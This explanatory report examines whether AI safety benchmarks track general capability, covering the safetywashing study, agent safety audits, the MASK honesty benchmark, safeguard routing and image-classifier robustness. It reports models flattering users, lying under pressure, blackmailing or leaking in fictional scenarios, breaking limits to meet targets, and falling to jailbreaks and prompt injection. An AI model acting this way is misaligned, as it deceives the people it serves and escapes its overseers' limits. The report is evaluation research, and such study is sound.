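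The low correlations are weak evidence about how bias changes with capability. For the ambiguous questions, the correlation is 30.8 per cent in base models and −37.3 per cent in chat models, while for CrowS-Pairs it changes from negative to positive. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation is not evidence that a benchmark measures bias well. Random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

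#### Scores that fall with capability

The negative correlations have several explanations. WMDP's follows from its design. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues count wrong answers as safe. Models that know more in general also know more about these subjects, so they get lower safety scores. The result is still a useful warning that growing capability can raise some risks while it improves other safety scores.

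Sycophancy is the most striking case because the scoring doesn't require it to correlate with capability. More capable models more often gave the answer the user seemed to want. The correlation was almost the same in base models, at −65.6 per cent, so conversational training alone can't explain it. A sycophantic model advising a military commander would tend to confirm what the commander already believed. If the trend held in newer models, sycophancy would increase as they improved.

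Ren and colleagues report that scores barely differed between models on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of models' conduct in text-based adventure games. More capable models may therefore rank lower without behaving much worse.

The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a collection of 410 harmful requests, and measured the share of attacks that failed. Correlations with capability were far more negative in base models than in chat models, at −79.2 per cent for human-written jailbreaks and −61.5 per cent for GCG. Even requests with no jailbreak gave −65.5 per cent, compared with −18.2 per cent in chat models. Base models have had no separate training to refuse, so a jailbreak has little to overcome. The most likely explanation is that weak base models weren't capable of producing anything harmful, which makes them look safe, as failed agents do on AgentHarm. Some of this effect may remain in the chat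 models' figures. Ren and colleagues also reused attacks developed on other models, so the results don't show how well a model would resist attacks adapted to it.

The correlation of −41.8 per cent in the image test may reflect how hard developers trained the classifiers against attacks, more than any tendency of capable classifiers to be fragile. The test used PGD, which calculates small changes to an image that push a classifier towards a wrong label. Almost all the classifiers had gone through adversarial training, in which developers include such altered images in the training data, and many shared the same few designs but were trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually makes a classifier harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

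### Predicting the correlation in advance

Ren and colleagues doubt that anyone could have guessed these results by thinking about the properties. Before most of their results, they set out the informal arguments on each side. On robustness to attack, one argument is that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for trivial tricks, so the problem will disappear as models improve. An opposing argument is that resisting attacks is like resisting poison, and a person who becomes more resistant to poison doesn't become more intelligent. Both sound reasonable, and the data support the first for ANLI and ImageNet-A and the second for jailbreaks and PGD.

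Scores on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what people consider right, rise with capability, while scores on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure how a model tends to behave, fall. This makes sense because general capability includes knowledge of ethics, but a model can classify flattery as wrong and still flatter. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fits the pattern, with a capability correlation of 71.7 per cent.

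Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowledge and propensity as an aid to discussion and warn against relying on it. A new propensity test may still turn out to measure capability, so its correlation with capability has to be calculated. The part of ETHICS on duties and exemptions, which tests knowledge, is an exception in their data, with a correlation of 38.8 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for the part on utilitarian judgements.

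The correlation between instruction-following and capability can change with the difficulty of the test alone. It was 57.8 per cent for IFEval, which checks simple requirements such as a word count. RuLES gives models rules to keep in a range of scenarios. The correlation was 41.6 per cent for its basic tests, 23.5 per cent when unrelated messages might lead the model to break a rule, and 16.1 per cent when the user tried to trick it into breaking one. More capable models were better at following easy instructions but had little advantage when users tried to trick them.

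### What Ren and colleagues recommend

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" mainly recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report how strongly its scores correlate with general capabilities across models. It also recommends that researchers design benchmarks with low correlations and that developers stop citing highly correlated ones as evidence of safety. The correlations need regular updating because a new training technique can change them.

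*PropensityBench* (2025), a later test of agents' propensity for dangerous behaviour, reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and models' ratings on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the highest propensities for dangerous behaviour. However, the ratings are a rough substitute for a capabilities score. In Ren and colleagues' data, Chatbot Arena ratings had a correlation of 62.1 per cent with general capability, so models could rank quite differently on the two.

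The advice rests on the view that safety researchers should work on properties that are unlikely to improve with capability alone. If a benchmark captures a safety property well and its score rises with capability, larger models will probably improve the property without further safety research. This reasoning doesn't hold if the benchmark misses the property. People who work on alignment worry about rare failures in systems much more capable than today's, and a high correlation on MT-Bench doesn't show that greater capability will prevent them. Ren and colleagues accept that such failures may persist, and conclude that current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

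A good safety technique could also raise the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability. If every developer adopted a defence against jailbreaks that worked better in larger models, resistance to jailbreaks would rise with capability. Ren and colleagues would count that as a success, because later models would inherit the improvement. A high correlation can therefore mean that the benchmark is really a capability test, or that safety research has already produced a technique that works better in more capable models.

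### The general factor in newer models

A single capabilities score is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people's scores on mental tests in 1904 and proposed that one factor, general intelligence, explained it. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores. The share has often been higher for language models, and Krakauer points to reasons that have no parallel in people. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text and target benchmarks they know.

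Benchmark scores have continued to correlate with one another since Ren and colleagues' study. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks using models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs had only five models in common. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, since models released many years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

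Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how much of the general factor reflects progress over time, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. A related analysis divided the shared variance among three factors. The main one accounted for 74.5 per cent, which fell by 14.9 points after removing the effect of release date. A large general factor therefore remains after allowing for newer models being better at most things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models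 and ten benchmarks.

A single number for each model can also help predict its scores on individual benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the S-shaped capability curve described earlier to whole benchmarks, with one ability value for each of 179 models and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted values accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores. The errors differed between developers. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

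Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same difference using principal component analysis. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and explained about half of the variance. The second, which was barely larger than chance would produce, separated models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

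Other researchers also find that a single factor doesn't capture all the variation in benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and needed two factors to explain over 90 per cent of the variation on benchmarks that models shared. Zhu found that several factors predicted a missing benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the linear methods that worked best. Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, the later figure comes from only four models. These can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of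 the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The much larger samples from 2026 are better evidence, and they show a strong general factor.

None of these studies establishes why the factor exists. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the alternative, "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

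The same ambiguity affects safety scores. Truthfulness might rise with capability because a model that knows more makes fewer mistakes, in which case any developer who builds a stronger model will also get a more truthful one. It might also rise because the developers with the most computing power spend the most on making their models truthful. A military laboratory that built an equally capable model without that spending would then get a less truthful one, and nobody could predict this from the correlation across commercial models.

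## Re-tests on newer models and agents

Since 2025, researchers have compared capability and safety across newer models, including models that act as agents. In these studies, knowledge and task success still rise together, but honesty under pressure and avoidance of harmful actions often do not. Models of similar capability from different developers can also differ widely in safety. But the samples are small, and other factors can create or hide a correlation.

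### What a correlation across models cannot show

More capable models are usually newer, and newer models have probably had more safety training. That extra training may make safety scores rise with capability even if capability does not improve safety. A reader raised this objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about Ren, Basart and colleagues' 2024 study. The reader added that if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their models, scores for lacking that knowledge could start to rise with capability. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The researcher thought the method made most sense for models with the same kind of training or from the same family.

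Pooling models from different laboratories can reverse a correlation, as an invented example shows. Laboratory A has three models that resist 30, 28 and 26 per cent of attacks, in order of increasing capability. Laboratory B's three models are all more capable than A's. They resist 80, 78 and 76 per cent, in the same order, and their rates are higher than A's because B trains all its models harder against attack. The rank correlation between capability and resistance is +0.54 across the six models, but −1 within each laboratory.

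Models from the same developer tend to make the same errors, so twenty models from five developers provide less evidence than twenty independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong answers to choose from, models guessing at random would agree a third of the time. Across 71 models, pairs agreed about 60 per cent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, other things being equal. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

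Correlations across small groups of models can also be misleading. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that were better at recognising harmless agent behaviour tended to complete more harmful tasks. The rank correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as often as unrelated rankings would by chance. The correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

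### Task success, blackmail and jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues' July 2026 audit covers up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. It uses R-Judge, AgentHarm and two tests of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. All 22 models have scores on one of the prompt injection tests, InjecAgent, but only five have scores on the other, AgentDojo, which is too few to conclude much.

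To measure capability, Wang and colleagues gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, then standardised the two scores and averaged them. They compared this composite with three outcomes from outside the four safety benchmarks. The first was success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer over several turns. The second was how often the model avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information, across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was resistance to 50 harmful requests, each put into three jailbreak templates. The table gives rank correlations with the composite, and the number of models in brackets.

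| Outcome | Models from 2024–25 | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20) | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

Models that knew more were better at customer service but, in the first group, more likely to blackmail or leak. The evidence that these two correlations differ is stronger than the evidence that the second is negative. On the 20 models with both scores, the correlations differed by 1.00 (95 per cent interval 0.49 to 1.48). The interval for the negative correlation of −0.44 runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so there may be no relationship.

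The negative correlation weakened when Wang and colleagues added 19 models. Among the new models alone, the correlation was +0.07, which might mean that developers have begun to train this behaviour out of their most capable systems. It might also be chance, since the interval for the change between the two groups includes zero. The mix of developers doesn't explain the difference, because the median correlation was −0.17 in subsets of the larger group that had the original mix. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the customer-service tasks on the new models, so nobody knows whether the contrast with task success still holds.

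An audit of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.4 between a safety benchmark and an outcome only about a third of the time. The one clear link between a safety benchmark and an outcome was AgentHarm's partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Because models from one developer tend to be alike, Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models and got an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no AgentHarm score, and the interval would include zero if both had scored as very safe.

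R-Judge shows that the same set of answers can track capability under one scoring rule but not another. Its main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so always answering "unsafe" scores well. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the safe records but caught only about 55 per cent of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702, hardly better than the 0.690 for labelling everything unsafe. The next table compares F1 with specificity, which is the share of safe records that a model labels safe, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records the model catches.

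| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 | 0 |

Specificity looks independent of capability across models, but a model that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy better measures whether a model can tell safe behaviour from unsafe, and it rises with capability. This makes sense because in R-Judge a model judges other agents' behaviour, which is closer to a test of ability than to a test of its own conduct.

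### Differences between developers

Once the group had grown to 41 models, Wang and colleagues could compare models within each of six developers. The figures are again rank correlations with the composite.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
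| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

More capable models behaved better at OpenAI and Anthropic and worse at Google, Meta and Mistral. No single developer's result is good evidence, because each covers few models. If four models were ordered at random, for example, the correlation would be −1 one time in 24.

Models of similar capability can differ widely in safety. Among three models with capability composites of about 0.8, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99 per cent of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 in 19 per cent. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of that in resisting jailbreaks. Differences in training are the obvious explanation, but the comparison can't establish it. The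 composite measures knowledge and reasoning, so two models with the same score may still differ in how well they act as agents.

Other results also suggest that safety does not closely track general capability. In *PropensityBench*, Claude 4 Sonnet was much less inclined to dangerous behaviour than most of the models with higher user ratings. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, allows comparisons between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's capability measure but 0.09 lower on its harm score, where higher is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and only 0.11 higher on the harm score. These comparisons remove most differences between companies, though each involves only two models.

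If the developer matters this much, a government can't use the capability of a rival's model to predict how safely it will behave. It would need to test the model or know how the developer trained it.

### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another is indirect evidence about capability. Suppose two safety scores x and y each have a correlation with capability k. Their correlation with each other can't be lower than

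r(xk) · r(yk) − √((1 − r(xk)²)(1 − r(yk)²))

If two benchmarks each correlate with capability at 0.9, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. So benchmarks that rank models in unrelated orders can't all mainly measure capability.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared the rankings of twelve newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent under pressure to meet a performance target will break ethical or legal limits. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for five of the models; lower is safer.

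| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured how well the four rankings agree using Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They found a W of 0.10.

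The InjecAgent and AgentDojo columns are doubtful, however. Ten of the twelve models resisted every InjecAgent attack, so that benchmark barely ranks them. Both benchmarks test prompt injection, yet every AgentDojo attack succeeded against three of those ten models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result a real weakness of agents that follow instructions very well. They point out that models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel. But a fault in the test set-up could also recur in every setting, so the reversal for Grok 4.20 may not be real.

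The grading of AgentHarm is a smaller concern. GPT-5.4 graded all the models, including itself, and Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own developer. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ODCV-Bench is firmer evidence, because a panel of four judges graded that test and the two models' 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. Both models had the same score on AgentHarm, so refusing harmful requests does not guarantee that a model will respect limits when it has a target to meet.

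A score that is unrelated to capability may still be a poor measure of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81 per cent test only for risks the designers defined in advance, and 79 per cent reduce safety to the share of tests a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues describe many scores as proxies for proxies, because a set of prompts stands in for a danger in the world and a refusal rate stands in for the model's behaviour.

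They illustrate the gap with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, by multiplying the share of requests it does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm, which make up 0.05 per cent of conversations, and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93 per cent. The estimated exposure is therefore about one unrefused request in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. These estimates differ by a factor of about 800, while the shares of requests not refused differ by a factor of about seven. The estimates do not measure how much harm each answer does.

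### Honesty and accuracy

A model may make a false statement because it lacks the right answer, or because it has the right answer and states something else. A benchmark such as TruthfulQA doesn't separate the two, so a model with more knowledge can look more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed 1,500 test items to separate them.

Each item concerns a fact with a definite answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. Neutral prompts then ask about the same fact three times, and yes-or-no items add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. The model lies if its statement under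 pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 15 per cent and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate.

Grok 2 lied on 63.0 per cent of items, DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5, GPT-4o on 44.5, Llama 3.1 405B on 28.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6 per cent of the time.

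Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was +0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more and lie more. This is strong evidence that honesty does not simply come with scale, but the negative correlation probably overstates how much worse larger models behave. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of items on which a model lies, and under the definition used, a model can't lie on an item where it has no consistent belief. Suppose a weak model has a consistent belief on 60 per cent of items and a strong one on 90 per cent, and each lies on 40 per cent of those items. The weak model scores 76 per cent and the strong one 64, although they are equally willing to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues did find that larger models give consistent answers more often.

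They also tried to make two Llama 2 models more honest. A prompt telling the model to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight version and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-weight version. Training that pushed the models' internal activity towards the patterns that honest prompts produce raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Developers can therefore improve honesty without building a larger model, but honesty scores can't show whether either method leaves general capability unchanged.

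### One model with two sets of safeguards

The comparisons so far give each model one capability score and one safety score, but a released product is often a model plus separate safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The two products can therefore differ in how much they help an attacker, even though the model is equally capable in both.

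Safeguards can also change a capability score. When Anthropic released an earlier version, Fable 5, it sent queries on certain topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, separate classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

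The testing company Vals AI therefore scored Fable 5 twice, once with the answers from Opus 4.8 counted and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's overall index score hardly changed, falling from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that Wang and colleagues used, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and its rank from second to 94th.

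A study that measured capability with GPQA and counted refusals as failures would rank Fable 5 close to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because Fable 5's safeguards block some science questions. The same safeguards would raise its score on tests of misuse, so the study could report that safer models are less capable even though the underlying model's capability had not changed. The safeguards still impose an alignment tax on users who ask legitimate science questions. Sharing a safeguard classifier of this kind with a rival would not make the rival's model better at its tasks, but it would also do little to stop the rival's own military from misusing the model, because the military could switch the classifier off.

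Developers' choices about which models to release can also distort correlations. If developers hold back capable models that behave badly, outside researchers test only the ones that were released. Safety may then seem to improve with capability even if it does not improve across all the models that developers train.

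## Testbeds of image classifiers under changed conditions

Studies of language models have to use the models that developers release, which differ in size, data and safety training all at once. Researchers who work on image classifiers can train thousands of models themselves and change one thing at a time, which has let them study how accuracy under distribution shift depends on ordinary accuracy. In many of their tests, a model's ordinary accuracy predicts its accuracy under shift almost exactly, but some of the exceptions matter for military use.

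### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from modern neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. They measured each model's accuracy on new images of the kind it had learned from and on images from changed conditions, then plotted one against the other. For most of the changes in conditions, the points fell close to a single rising line.

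The table shows how close the models lie to the line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every model lies exactly on it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Changed condition | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
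| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

A high R² doesn't mean that the shift is harmless. Models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but they lose it in a predictable way.

Miller and colleagues then varied the size of the models and how they were trained. Larger and smaller models stayed on the same line, as did models tested after each pass through the training data and CIFAR-10 models trained on between 1 and 80 per cent of the images. More data of the same kind made a model better on both tests, moving it up the line but not above it. They found the same for the satellite images and the simulated fog.

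### Why the line is straight

The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Miller and colleagues use the probit transform, which converts each accuracy into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2, so the step from 84.1 to 97.7 per cent counts as much as the step from 50 to 84.1 per cent. This makes sense because the last few errors are the hardest to remove.

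They also offer a simple theory of why this scale works. Suppose that there are two classes of image, and that each image is a list of d numbers scattered around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w adds up the weighted numbers and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Its accuracy, with Φ for the cumulative bell curve, satisfies

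Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = w·μ / (σ|w|)

In the new conditions, the distance between the classes is multiplied by α, the scatter is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (w·Δ/|w|)

The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the random direction. With many numbers per image, this overlap is tiny, typically around 1/√d. Ignoring it leaves a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier because the shift weakens the signal equally for all of them.

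With a slope of 0.7, the line gives these values:

| Ordinary accuracy, % | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Shifted accuracy, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 64.3 | 5.7 |
| 84.1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 75.8 | 8.3 |
| 90.0 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5 | 8.5 |
| 97.7 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 91.9 | 5.8 |

The drop widens and then narrows, so a plot of the raw percentages would curve.

The theory describes data far simpler than real photographs, but it helps explain when the linear trend should fail. It assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. This is false if an attacker chooses the direction, and may be false if the classifier has already seen data from the new conditions. The theory also assumes that the scatter of the data keeps its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this second assumption by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with noise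 of equal strength in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images.

### Satellite images

The satellite test is the closest of these to military work. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presents more than a million images from over 200 countries for training models to recognise how buildings and land are used. Its 62 categories, some of them drawn from a NATO dictionary of geographic features, include airstrips, shipyards and tunnel openings. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, released the collection for a public contest, according to *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020).

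In the version Miller and colleagues used, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The training set has 76,863 images, according to *Suitability Filter* (2025). Miller and colleagues scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst, which is a harder test than an average across regions. The R² of 0.984 means that a classifier that is better at recognising airstrips in the old images is also better, by a predictable amount, at recognising them in the new ones. Even so, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) reports that leading models for this data set all did significantly worse on the later years.

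Pretraining on ImageNet raised both accuracies but left the satellite models on the same line, while it moved the wildlife-camera models to a different one. Miller and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that models learn from ImageNet's photographs to recognise things from many angles. This would help with a camera in a new place but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

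An army should be careful about relying on the satellite result. All the images came from one company's satellites, and the people on the ground had no particular reason to disguise their shipyards. The results could be quite different with a new sensor or a camouflaged airstrip.

### The hospital slides

In Camelyon17, models classify microscope images of tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The spread remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on artificially varied copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

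This probably represents an army's switch to a new camera better than the satellite data does. If the army had several classifiers with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy, that figure would be almost no help in predicting which of them would still work with the new camera.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relationship on these slides can reverse. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer training slightly raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They found similar reversals, to differing extents, in four of five other data sets.

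The usual cause is a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives the example of a model trained on pictures of cows mainly on grass and camels mainly on sand, which then labels any animal on grass a cow. The more the model relies on the grass, the better it does on pictures like those it was trained on and the worse it does on a cow in the desert. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data negative.

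Teney and colleagues think earlier researchers missed the reversals because of the models they compared. When the team kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared, leaving only a vertical spread.

### Effective robustness and what raises it

If most models lie on a line, a method for making models robust should lift them above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, write effective robustness as

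ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model without any special treatment.

A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose a classifier on the line with a slope of 0.7 scores 97.7 per cent on ordinary images and 91.9 per cent under shift. If half its answers are replaced with coin tosses, it scores about 73.9 and 71.0 per cent. The line predicts 67.3 per cent under shift at 73.9 per cent ordinary accuracy, so the classifier's effective robustness is now +3.7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a model's shifted accuracy when a method is applied to it, which here is −21 points. They count a method as useful only if both figures are positive.

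Of the 204 ImageNet models tested, 86 had some treatment meant to make them robust. On new sets of natural photographs, most of the treatments made little or no difference once ordinary accuracy was taken into account. On one test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks scored an average of 6.7 points higher than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But among those built on one standard design, relative robustness, which compares a treated model's accuracy on the changed images with that of the same model untreated, averaged −8.5 points.

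Good results on artificial changes, such as blur and simulated snow, did not reliably predict good results on natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Training a classifier on summer photographs with snow added by software therefore gives weak grounds for expecting it to cope with a real winter.

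Training on larger and more varied data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. One model trained with 300 million extra images gained 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, where the line predicted a drop of 8.6 points. Another model trained on the same images gained nothing. Some treatments did better on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, where one attack-resistant model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

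CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns by matching images with their captions, brought much larger gains the next year. It can classify images zero-shot, meaning from the names of the classes alone, without training on labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75 per cent of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under seven natural shifts.

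The same study gives one of the clearest examples of accuracy improving without robustness. The researchers trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

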